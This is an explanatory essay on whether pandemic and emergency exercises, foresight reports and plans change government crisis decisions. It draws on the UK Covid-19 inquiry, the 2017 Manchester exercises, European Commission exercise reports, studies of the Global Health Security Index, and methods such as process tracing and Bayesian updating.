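# Do foresight and preparedness exercises change what governments decide in a crisis?

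## Exercises, foresight reports and plans, and how they could affect a decision

Government officials rehearse invented emergencies, analysts write reports on possible futures, and departments draw up plans for floods, epidemics, attacks and bank failures. This work is meant to help whoever holds office act sooner or choose better in a real emergency.

The United Kingdom's government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, and in 2019 the country came second of 195 in the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of readiness for outbreaks. But *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public Covid-19 inquiry that Hallett chairs, concluded that the country had been "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone for the coronavirus. The UK Government has since accepted that the country was not as prepared as it should have been.

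Officials had prepared for a pandemic. Hallett found "reams of documentation" and a national pandemic strategy from 2011, but the government all but abandoned the strategy when it first encountered the virus, and officials largely improvised. They had also held exercises, but she found that they had learned too little from them. How this can happen depends on what each kind of preparation consists of and how it could reach a prime minister.

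### The tools and what each should produce

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), is a common US doctrine for exercises. It separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they respond in real time.

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to a fictional crisis without deploying any staff or equipment. A facilitator presents the event, puts problems to the group and leads the discussion. *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), guidance from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, includes a four-hour example in its annexes. In the scenario, staff lose access to one computer system after another on the Tuesday after a holiday weekend. The next day, they learn that intruders wrecked one of their offices overnight. The organisers make some senior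 managers unavailable to find out who else has the authority to decide. The exercise should produce a list of changes to plans and procedures, and change how participants see the problem. British officials also use a harsher version, the stress test, in which facilitators attack the assumptions behind a plan.

In a functional exercise, the staff of a crisis centre respond in real time to news of a fictional event, which controllers feed them. They run the response as they would in a real crisis, but the movement of vehicles, supplies and field teams is usually simulated. The exercise should show whether they can manage a response under pressure. In a live exercise, which FEMA calls full-scale, teams and equipment can go to the scene and act as if the incident had occurred, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*. Live exercises test whether a plan works physically and what resources it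 uses, and a drill does the same for a single task. Live exercises often involve operational staff well below the level of ministers, so one may show that ambulance crews can clear a hospital without showing whether a cabinet would order them to.

Wargames come from the armed forces. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024) gives the British definition of a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions shape events and events shape their next decisions. NATO likewise requires that players make decisions and receive feedback on them. It also requires friction, meaning that the game's mechanics get in the players' way. The feedback distinguishes wargames from most tabletop exercises, where the story can move to its next stage whatever the group has just agreed. A wargame should therefore produce insight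 into choices. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) calls it a tool for "exploring and informing human decision-making", and notes that players often discover decisions that nobody had expected them to face.

After any of these exercises, somebody should write an after-action report that records what the exercise or a real response showed and what should change. FEMA pairs it with an improvement plan that lists the corrective actions.

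The remaining tools, foresight reports and plans, are documents. A foresight report describes possible futures or risks so that decision-makers can prepare for them. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) describes two of the methods used to produce such reports: horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities, and scenarios, descriptions of what the future might be like. Both differ from forecasts, which extend past trends. The Government Office for Science wants policies that still work if those trends break.

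A risk register is a government's list of the dangers it takes most seriously, usually with a judgement of how likely and damaging each is. It should help ministers decide where to direct money and attention. For the twelve years before Covid-19, British governments published national risk assessments of this kind, covering natural events, serious accidents and malicious acts. The assessments routinely included pandemics, according to Martin, Kan and Fink in *Crisis Preparation in the Age of Long Emergencies*, a study from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

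A preparedness plan goes further than an exercise or a foresight report because it assigns the tasks people will carry out if the crisis comes. A plan that only describes an epidemic, as a foresight report can, has failed. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) advises readers not to rely on a plan until people have exercised it and shown that it works.

Nearly all these tools directly produce a document or a memory, and something else has to happen before either affects a decision.

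### Two routes into the room

One way an exercise or report can affect a decision is through an official who took part in it or read it. When a crisis begins, the official remembers it, recognises the pattern and argues for acting on it. This takes little extra effort and is flexible, since a person can adapt a lesson to a crisis that differs from the script. It also depends heavily on luck, because the official must still be in post, must be in the room or able to influence someone who is, and must win the argument.

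Tom Inglesby, who directs the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, had helped to run several of the best-known American pandemic simulations, but he was not one of the officials deciding the government's response to the new coronavirus. On 26 January 2020 he posted a 25-part Twitter thread on what the United States should do, including securing protective equipment for health workers and very large numbers of reliable tests. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* describes the thread and reports that the federal government was then doing little beyond screening some air travellers. Taking part in an exercise also doesn't teach people about problems the exercise left out. Kelly Wroblewski, who represented public-health laboratories, had played in a federal pandemic exercise only months before the government's own test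 kits failed, and she told the magazine that simulations often overlooked laboratory testing.

The other route is through standing capabilities and prepared options, which leaders can use in a crisis even if nobody remembers why they exist. Standing capabilities are staff, stocks, systems, contracts or legal powers ready for immediate use. Prepared options are measures worked out in enough detail for leaders to adopt within days. In 2001, prominent Americans took part in Dark Winter, a simulation of a smallpox attack in which the national vaccine supply ran out. Soon afterwards, the US government committed to building up a national supply of smallpox vaccine. Had smallpox returned years later, a president who had never heard of Dark Winter could still have ordered vaccination. It is less clear how much credit the exercise deserves, because Inglesby himself also names the terrorist and anthrax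 attacks of 2001 as reasons why Congress acted.

Conversely, a government cannot choose a measure it has no means to carry out. Hallett found that Britain lacked a system it could scale up to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Even a minister who remembered every exercise since 2003 could not have chosen mass contact tracing in the first weeks, because no such service existed. Hallett is presumably referring to this when she writes that, with better preparation, leaders would have taken many of their hardest decisions "in a very different context".

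Capabilities cost money every year for an event that may never come, and they can be designed for a different emergency from the one that happens. Martin and colleagues describe a British crisis system that other countries admired, but that was built mainly for emergencies shorter and more local than a pandemic, such as floods and terrorist attacks. They also acknowledge that a system designed for something as large as Covid-19 might handle smaller, more likely emergencies less well.

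In practice the routes overlap. After SARS, a related coronavirus, killed more than 70 people in Taiwan in 2003, the Taiwanese government mapped out an emergency-response network and then held outbreak exercises every year for 17 years. The network is a capability, and the yearly exercises keep people able to use it. It is hard to say which mattered more in 2020, or how much either owed to the experience of SARS. J. Stephen Morrison, a health-policy specialist in Washington who described the Taiwanese exercises to Scientific American, doubts whether simulations can influence policymakers who have not lived through an epidemic.

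### Five steps, and what they multiply to

Whichever route it takes, an exercise or report has to get through roughly the same sequence before it changes what a government does:

1. The scenario resembles the eventual crisis in the ways that matter for decisions.
2. The exercise or report reaches the people who will decide, or those who will advise them.
3. Somebody acts on the findings, by changing a plan, filling a stock, training staff or drafting a legal power.
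4. Leaders recognise the crisis within the decision window, the time in which an action can still prevent most of the harm.
5. Leaders choose the option that the preparation made available.

Britain fell short at the first step in this list, because it had planned for influenza, and again at the third. In the United States, much of the damage came at the last step. American experts had the scenarios and many of the tools, but Scientific American points out that no simulation had explored a White House that sidelined its own public-health agency.

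Some invented numbers show why a loss at any point matters so much. Suppose that each step goes right 70% of the time, which sounds respectable. The chance that all five go right is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. Improving a single step from 70% to 90% lifts the total only to about 22%. If one step succeeds just 10% of the time, perfection everywhere else cannot bring the total above 10%. An exercise programme can therefore become much more realistic, and much better attended, with almost no effect on decisions, if nobody ever funds the findings.

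The multiplication is correct only if 70% is the chance of success at each step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. If 70% is instead the average success rate across many governments, the result depends on whether the same governments tend to succeed at every step, and there is good reason to think they do. A prime minister who worries about pandemics is more likely to attend the exercise, pay for what it recommends, take the early warnings seriously and use the plan. Suppose half of governments are attentive and complete each step 90% of the time, and the other half are inattentive and complete each step 50% of the time. The average at every step is still 70%. But attentive governments complete the whole chain 59% of the time and inattentive ones about 3%. The overall rate is therefore 31%, nearly double the earlier figure, and almost all of the successes come from attentive governments.

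In principle, five steps that each succeed 70% of the time on average could have an overall success rate anywhere from 0 to 70%, depending on how much the failures cluster in the same cases. The rate would be 70% if the same cases succeeded at every step. It would be zero if the failures were spread out enough to cover every case, which is possible because five failure rates of 30% add up to 150%.

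Success at one step can make a later one harder. For example, officials who have worked seriously on one scenario for years may be slower to recognise a different one. Hallett thought it understandable that Britain gave priority to influenza, but not that it did so "to the effective exclusion" of other diseases. The first two steps may also conflict, if the scenario dramatic enough to get a minister to spend an afternoon on it is not the one most likely to occur.

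Preparation can also help when a step in the chain fails or is skipped. Masks stockpiled for influenza still protect nurses against another respiratory virus, even if the scenario was poor. Preparation can also happen during a crisis. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, recalls in the Bundeswehr's *Wargame Handbuch* that when he led the federal coronavirus crisis team, he and his staff wargamed the next wave of infections. By then they had already completed most of the chain, because they didn't need to guess the scenario or find an audience, and everyone had recognised the emergency.

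For these reasons, 17% is not an estimate of how often preparation works. The calculation can help find where a particular effort failed, and it gives a reason to doubt any programme shown to be strong at only one step.

### Decisions, outcomes and skill

People who say an exercise "worked" may mean any of three things. It may have changed a decision, if leaders gave an order they would not have given without the preparation, or gave it earlier. It may have improved the outcome, if fewer people died or lost their livelihoods. Or it may have built skill, if officials came away knowing their roles, the plan and their counterparts in other agencies.

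The most direct purpose of exercises is to build skill, but even that often goes unmeasured. The Cabinet Office's sample report on its four-hour tabletop exercise states that the exercise was not a test of anyone's competence. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance, evaluators judge an exercise against its own objectives. One sample objective is to improve understanding of the likely impacts of a catastrophic environmental accident, which an exercise could fully achieve without changing any decision.

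Preparation can improve outcomes without changing decisions. Two health ministers may give identical orders to protect hospital staff when only one has a warehouse full of protective equipment. Standing capabilities such as stockpiles often help patients in this way, but that does not show that preparation changed the minister's decision. Preparation can also change a decision, possibly for the worse, as when leaders faithfully follow a plan written for a different disease.

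Outcomes also have too many other causes to measure directly what exercises contributed. Martin and colleagues note that Britain's Covid-19 death rate was worse than the European average for most of 2020 and began to move closer to it only with the vaccination programme that started that December. They also note that South Korea could trace contacts in ways that Britain could not, because the two states differ in how much access they have to personal data. Comparing countries' death rates does not separate these factors from the effect of exercises. Taiwan had recorded seven Covid-19 deaths by August 2020, very few for a place so close to the first outbreak. To count this as evidence that its 17 years of exercises helped, one would need some idea of what Taiwan's leaders would have ordered without them.

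## How to tell whether preparation changed a decision

Nobody can observe what leaders in Taiwan or elsewhere would have ordered without their exercises, so researchers have to infer it from comparisons between governments, participants' memories, and documents written at the time.

### The missing comparison

Randomly assigning some governments to hold exercises, as a medical trial assigns patients to a treatment, would show whether exercises change decisions. But governments are not assigned this way, and a country may go decades between national emergencies of the same kind. Governments that exercise a lot also tend to be attentive in other ways, so a good response may owe more to that attention than to the exercises. Researchers can still run experiments on individual steps between an exercise and a crisis decision. Beerens, Tehler and Pelzer, in *How Can We Make Disaster Management Evaluations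 More Useful?*, used real evaluation documents in an experiment with 84 Dutch mayors and crisis managers. Such work can lead to better reports, but it measures opinions of reports outside a crisis, not decisions such as whether to order an evacuation.

Hindsight also introduces bias, by drawing attention to the exercises that happened to resemble the later crisis. Two exercises from late 2019 now look prophetic. In October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held Event 201, a tabletop exercise about a new coronavirus that spread from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million. In December South Korean officials rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia from China. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* (Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021) also describes American exercises from 2018 and 2019 about a parainfluenza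 virus and an influenza virus, which few people would now call prophetic. The European Commission's exercises covered an even wider range of scenarios, including smallpox, contaminated milk powder, a collision involving a chemical cargo ship and a return of SARS (Utheim, Gawad and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union*).

With enough exercises, almost any crisis will resemble one of them. If organisers hold 50 exercises, and each independently has a 5% chance of closely resembling the next crisis, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A researcher who looks back from the crisis will therefore usually find an exercise that closely resembles it, even if the organisers had no special insight. A safer method is to list every exercise held before the crisis and then ask what each one changed.

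Prevented crises cause the opposite error, because there is no crisis to look back from. The best-known case is the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing them. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since over whether the repairs worked or the danger was small.

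Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less and also had little trouble. Those countries are a poor control group, though, because they relied less on old custom-built software and could buy products that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. Counting failures on the day therefore cannot settle the argument. The engineers' own records are better evidence, since they show which faults the repair teams found and what those faults would have done. An engineer can also test an unrepaired copy of a program by setting its clock forward. This shows whether one repair was needed, but not whether the whole repair programme was worth its cost.

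Nobody can rerun a cabinet meeting without the earlier preparation to see whether ministers would have decided differently. Any study that begins with a list of national crises is also distorted, because it leaves out the crises that preparation prevented. If good preparation stops six outbreaks out of ten before a minister hears of them, the list will contain only the other four.

### What researchers have measured

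Most studies of exercises stop soon after the exercise ends. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, searched four medical databases and analysed 86 studies, 65 of them from the United States. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about plans and procedures and felt more competent and confident. Organisations most often gained a list of gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, and the reviewers could not tell whether the early gains lasted.

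Research has advanced little since then. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) re-examined those 86 studies, ran a new search and selected 15 studies that offered lessons on how to design an exercise. Based on the data sources they list, 12 of the 15 relied at least partly on participants' own feedback, and none used data on how participants acted in a later real emergency. One study followed up with its participants after six months. Because the reviewers were looking for design lessons, the 15 studies do not represent all research on exercises. But the reviewers also describe the effect on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research, supported by a few studies of hospitals and first responders.

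*From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026), a map of public evidence on European health security, has a similar imbalance. Of its 21 observations on exercises and learning, seven are based on completed exercises and one on a real event.

Participants' ratings are a poor substitute for evidence of what they later do, partly because the ratings are nearly always high. Thornton and colleagues report that between 70% and 90% of participants in Exercise Cygnus, the British influenza exercise of 2016, agreed that it had achieved its aim. After a Scottish series the year before, 90% said that the exercises had mainly or completely met their objectives. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (2024) reports that more than 85% of participants in exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia felt better prepared for a future emergency. If nearly every exercise scores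 this well, the scores cannot show which ones will change a response.

The field of evaluation has offered few alternatives to ratings. Beerens and Tehler (2016) set out to map the research in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* because no comprehensive overview existed. According to a later Lund University thesis, *Improving disaster response evaluations*, it remained unclear whether evaluations achieve their purpose or how they contribute to preparedness.

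### An exercise and a bombing two months apart

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Manchester, where health services held two exercises on a mass-casualty attack in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. Exercise Socrates simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 casualties. Both used a new draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

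In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed health workers who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks in Britain. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about the Manchester Arena bombing, and interviewed 21 people. They could compare the 36 respondents who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not.

The groups hardly differed on most questions. People who had taken part in an exercise rated their own response at 4.06 on average and the others rated theirs at 3.94, a gap that chance could easily produce. About nine in ten in each group said their role had been clear. But those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training (3.61 against 3.06), and 24 of the 28 people who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Only 5 of 13 said the same of Elsa, the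 tabletop exercise.

The interviews contain much stronger evidence about decisions. One responder said that, on the night, people chose to follow the draft plan only because the Socrates exercise had given them confidence in it. With the plan in use, ambulance controllers did not have to telephone hospitals to ask how many patients each could take. Another interviewee had learned in the exercise to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and was "very clear that I behaved differently that night".

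These accounts can be true even though the groups' scores were so close. If commanders follow a better plan because of an exercise, every responder benefits, including those who never attended. Some non-participants also told colleagues who had attended that they were glad to have them there because they knew what to do. Such spillovers make the difference between the groups smaller than the exercise's actual effect.

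Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence", which goes too far. They relied on people's recollections, collected between August and December, when everyone knew that the response had gone well. People who value exercises may also be more likely to answer a survey about them. Several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped to test the plan. Still, the decision to use the plan is specific, and the interviewee gave a reason for it that could be checked against records and other people's accounts. A regional health system made that decision within hours of an attack, under a plan its staff had rehearsed eight weeks earlier. Cabinets seldom face a crisis so soon after a rehearsal, and one Manchester responder doubted whether the training would have come back as easily after six months.

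### When the same lesson returns

Utheim and colleagues instead compared documents. They extracted 357 recommendations from the reports of 17 exercises and two reviews of real responses that the European Commission had organised between 2005 and 2018. They then looked for recommendations that resembled the ten early lessons from Covid-19 that the Commission published in 2021, and found matches for eight of the ten.

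Some of the Commission's lessons closely match recommendations from earlier exercises. In its first lesson, the Commission called for stronger surveillance and more comparable data. Exercises in 2005, 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2018 had produced similar recommendations, beginning with a proposal for real-time data entry that all the relevant bodies could see. Other exercises had produced recommendations for joint purchasing and regional stockpiles of medical supplies. The lesson on faster clinical research matched a recommendation from only one exercise, in 2010.

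This record shows that the problems were known, so European officials could hardly claim that the need for shared data surprised them. It also shows that an exercise can expose a weakness without predicting the right disease, since many of the scenarios did not involve a coronavirus.

It does not prove that nobody acted. A government may improve its data system after each exercise and still find it too slow for the next, larger event. Utheim and colleagues acknowledge that European agencies and tools changed a great deal over those years in ways that are hard to see from outside. However, only 6 of the 19 reports named who was responsible for each recommendation, which is separate evidence of poor follow-up.

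Eight matches out of ten is also less surprising than it sounds, because the 357 recommendations amount to about 36 for every lesson, and some of the lessons are very broad. One is that coordinated measures should become a reflex for Europe, and almost any international exercise would lead somebody to recommend better coordination. The Commission also organised the exercises and wrote the lessons, so some of the agreement may reflect its long-held views. A fairer test would ask people who did not know the purpose of the study to match the same 357 recommendations to both the original lessons and lessons from an unrelated crisis, such as a bank failure. If six of ten banking lessons also had a match, the original eight matches would mean much less.

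The comparison also starts from what mattered in Covid-19 and works backwards, so it does not show how many of the 357 recommendations would have been useful in 2020. An official in 2018 had all of them and did not know which ones the next crisis would make important. Matching texts cannot show what leaders would have done differently if agencies had carried out every recommendation. Utheim and colleagues conclude that better follow-up could have improved the response, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

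### The dispute over the Global Health Security Index

Covid-19 reached almost every country within months, which seemed to make up for the shortage of crises to study. Researchers could check whether countries had fewer deaths if they scored higher on the Global Health Security Index, which had ranked the United States just ahead of Britain.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared countries' preparedness scores with their reported Covid-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Before adjustment for other differences between countries, better-scoring countries tended to report somewhat more deaths. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After adjustment, the index had almost no association with deaths, with a rate ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no association.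 Age had a much stronger association, with each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over linked to a death rate about 10% higher.

The result depended heavily on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation across the major European Union countries and Britain began at 0.52, vanished by the end of 2020 and reached −0.55 by July 2021. The index was published in October 2019, before the pandemic, and an early outbreak in a well-connected country may be weak evidence of how well it was prepared.

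Two other distortions made high-scoring countries look worse. These countries tend to be rich and therefore have older populations, and Covid-19 mostly killed old people. They also record deaths more completely, whereas a country with few tests and poor death registers may have missed most of its Covid-19 deaths and so appeared to have done well.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal times, as estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation for 2020 and 2021. To deal with age, they calculated for each country

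comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US Covid-19 death rate in each age group × number of people in that age group).

The ratio divides a country's actual deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. Suppose the American rates were 10 Covid-19 deaths per 1,000 people over 65 and 1 per 1,000 younger people (both figures are invented). A country of one million with 200,000 people over 65 would have 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 expected deaths. A country of the same size with 50,000 people over 65 would have 500 + 950 = 1,450. If 2,000 people die in each, the raw death rates are identical, but the older country has a ratio of 0.71 and the younger one 1.38.

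This correction reversed the correlation between the index and excess deaths, from a weak 0.11 to −0.39. After adjustment for national income as well, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37), where the world average ratio was 1.79. A second analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows the same change in stages. For each additional 10% on the index, the ratio of reported death rates 300 days after a country's first case was 1.03. It fell to 0.93 after adjustment for incomplete data, and to 0.90 after adjustment for age as well, with a confidence interval that just reached 1.

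The early reversed link was therefore probably an artefact of differences in age and in how countries counted deaths. It is much less certain that there is a real protective link. When Ledesma and colleagues instead used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. The change per five points was 0.07 and 0.01 respectively, and both intervals included zero. They point out that those estimates depend more heavily on reported deaths. That may be a good reason to prefer the first set, but a finding that depends on the choice of estimates is not secure. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

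Wealth may explain much of the remaining link between preparedness scores and excess mortality. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging economies 47.4, and within each group the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Links are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this doesn't show that preparedness is useless, but it does suggest that a high score is partly a sign of being a rich and well-run state.

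The index provides even less evidence about exercises. One of its indicators covers whether a country exercises its response plans. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant association between this indicator and mortality after adjusting for income. Their estimate (−0.11, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.06) is compatible with either a useful effect or no effect. Government effectiveness had a clearer association, at −0.21. All of these studies count deaths, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether any leader had decided differently.

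### Three uses of one report

To tell whether preparation affected a decision, one has to examine how officials made it inside government. A mention of a report there doesn't necessarily show that the report influenced the decision. Researchers who study how officials use evidence distinguish between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

A hypothetical foresight report describes a severe pandemic and estimates what closing schools would achieve. If a minister who meant to keep schools open closes them after reading the estimates, the use is instrumental, because the report helped her decide. The use is conceptual if another official reads the report and stops thinking of a pandemic as mainly a problem for hospitals. For years afterwards he asks who will look after nurses' children, and his questions affect many plans that never cite the report. If another government closes its schools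 because its neighbours have done so and then quotes the report in parliament, the use is symbolic, because ministers are using the report to justify a choice they had already made.

Counting citations would easily find the third case but miss the second, conceptual change. This kind of change occurred in Manchester, where hospital staff had worried about the number of casualties the new plan would send them, but after the exercise thought they could probably cope. If nobody had interviewed them, this change would have left little trace.

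Symbolic use can still matter, since a minister may need a respectable document to win a vote or keep a policy in place. It can also be hard to separate from other kinds of use. In 2021 the European Union set up a health emergency authority to secure medical supplies, years after exercises had recommended joint purchasing and stockpiles. The recommendations may have shaped the authority, or the pandemic may have created the demand for it and the recommendations provided a justification. Utheim and colleagues think the pandemic triggered or accelerated many such changes.

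### Tracing the process within a case

Process tracing is a method for choosing between explanations like these when there is only one case. The researcher breaks the causal claim into steps and lists the main rival explanations. For each step, the researcher then works out what evidence to expect if the claim is true and what to expect if a rival is true.

The claim that the exercise led to the use of the Manchester plan has four steps: the exercise tested the plan, hospitals learned that they could handle the casualties it assigned to them, the people in charge on 22 May knew this, and they chose the plan for that reason. A rival explanation is that they would have used the plan anyway because it was their newest.

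Some evidence is necessary for the claim but does little to prove it. If the people who chose the plan had never heard the results of the exercise, the claim would be false, at least in this form. If they had heard the results, both the claim and its rival could still be true. Political scientists call this a hoop test. Other evidence, known as a smoking gun, is unlikely to exist unless the claim is true. An example would be a log from the night in which a commander first rejects the draft plan, then accepts it after a colleague describes how it performed in Socrates. The absence of such a log would prove little, because people in an emergency rarely write down their reasons.

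How much a piece of evidence should change one's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a government bans large gatherings early in an epidemic, as an exercise had recommended the year before. Researchers want to know whether the exercise caused the decision, meaning that without it the government would not have ordered the ban when it did. They initially put the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then they find a memo to the minister that cites the exercise. They think such a memo would exist in 60% of cases where the exercise caused the decision, and in 30% of cases where it did not, because officials like to support their advice with whatever is on file.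 The memo therefore doubles the odds to 1 to 2, which raises the probability to 33%, so it is still more likely that the exercise did not cause the decision.

A memo's date and content can matter more than its existence. Suppose the researchers had divided such memos into two kinds from the start. The first kind was written before the decision and explains why officials changed their advice after looking at the exercise again. It turns up in 30% of cases where the exercise was the cause and 2% of cases where it was not. The second kind cites the exercise in passing or was written after the decision, and it turns up in 30% and 28% of those cases, respectively. Among 1,000 decisions like this one, the numbers would be as follows.

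| What researchers find | Decisions the exercise caused (200) | Decisions it did not cause (800) | Chance that the exercise was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early memo that explains a change of advice | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| Any other memo that cites the exercise | 60 | 224 | 21% |
| No memo that cites it | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |

The second kind of memo barely moves the estimate from its starting point of 20%. Finding no memo lowers it, but not to zero.

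The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 5% would reach only about 44% after finding the early memo, while the first group of researchers reached 79% on the same evidence. Researchers should therefore publish their starting estimate and show how much the result changes with a different one.

They also have to avoid counting one piece of evidence several times. Suppose a press release and a ministerial speech repeat the sentence about the exercise from an ordinary memo. Treating the three documents as independent would double the odds three times, from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, and raise the probability to 67%. If the press office simply copied the memo, the odds should double only once, which leaves the probability at 33%. If an official who had opposed the ban said in an interview that the exercise changed her mind, that would add much more, because she has less reason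 to repeat the official account.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 30%, which is a guess at the share of decisions with other causes in which officials still cite an exercise. Researchers can estimate this share by collecting decisions that ministers announced before anyone consulted the exercise report, then counting how many of the later briefing papers cite the report.

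## Choosing the scenario and the audience

Somebody has to choose the subject of an exercise or report and decide who will take part in it or read it. A poor choice of subject can leave the most useful measures unexamined, and good lessons may reach only people with no power to use them if the audience is poorly chosen.

### One influenza pandemic stood for all the others

In their national risk assessments, British officials grouped similar dangers and wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group. Each scenario described a severe but plausible example and estimated how many people it would kill or harm. The officials intended these scenarios as illustrations, but Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the country's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, recorded unease that people would read them as predictions.

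The 2019 assessment had two infectious disease scenarios, and Hallett found a huge gap between them. In one, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and harmed another 32.8 million. In the other, an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza killed 200 and harmed 2,000. The health department had based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which never became a pandemic. Its expert advisers had said that an outbreak of this kind was likely, but that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely.

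The two scenarios also treated disease control in opposite ways. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza figures because their effect would depend on the virus, but in the 2019 scenario for a new disease they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. A planner who read both could reasonably conclude that Britain needed a small tracing service for rare diseases and a way to cope with mass illness from influenza. Neither scenario would have prompted anyone to ask how to trace the contacts of hundreds of thousands of people.

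The devolved governments offered little independent check on the UK assessment. Scottish officials mostly put Scottish population figures into it, Northern Ireland did the same, and Wales had no national risk register. The four governments therefore seemed to agree about the risk, but three of them were relying on the UK government's analysis. UK assessments published between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it existed.

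Influenza was still a sensible place to start. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett agrees that it was and still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff did not realistically have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Hallett therefore rejects the stronger claim, made by some witnesses, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

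Hammond's point about capacity deserves more weight than the black swan defence, but it doesn't justify having only one pandemic scenario. Instead of writing a separate plan for every virus, officials could have kept the influenza scenario and changed a few features that affect decisions, such as whether people infect others before they feel ill, how long the virus takes to spread from one person to the next, and whether any existing drug works against it.

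### What the 2011 strategy left unexamined

The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011, was the only strategy for a pandemic that the country had when Covid-19 arrived. Its planning assumptions were that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For the 2020 population, Hallett calculates that this meant up to

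67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

Planners had to prepare to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. People who called Britain well prepared meant that it should be able to manage this many deaths, not that it could prevent them.

The strategy was based on the belief that nobody could contain a new influenza virus, either in its country of origin or on arrival in Britain, and that local restrictions could not be relied on to gain time. The government would therefore encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives while taking basic precautions, and ask people with symptoms to stay at home. It would rely on voluntary compliance and use legal powers only as a last resort. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that this was a deliberate policy, which the government had reaffirmed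 in 2017.

Two other approaches, mitigation and suppression, got little attention. Mitigation slows an epidemic and lowers its peak so that hospitals can treat more of the sick, although a similar number of people may eventually catch the disease. Suppression aims to cut transmission enough that infections fall. The strategy described the effect of mitigation as uncertain and did not mention suppression. Officials had therefore not examined border screening, quarantine or contact tracing on a pandemic scale, or worked out when a compulsory lockdown might be justified and how to avoid needing one.

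They had not examined the side effects of such measures either. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Hammond that the risk assessment did not adequately capture how one risk could make others worse. She agreed to explore the problem, but the pandemic began before that work was complete. A government board later noted that the lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that no assessment had covered this risk. George Osborne, who was chancellor until 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had not planned for a whole population staying at home for months, and that as far as he knew no other Western finance ministry had either.

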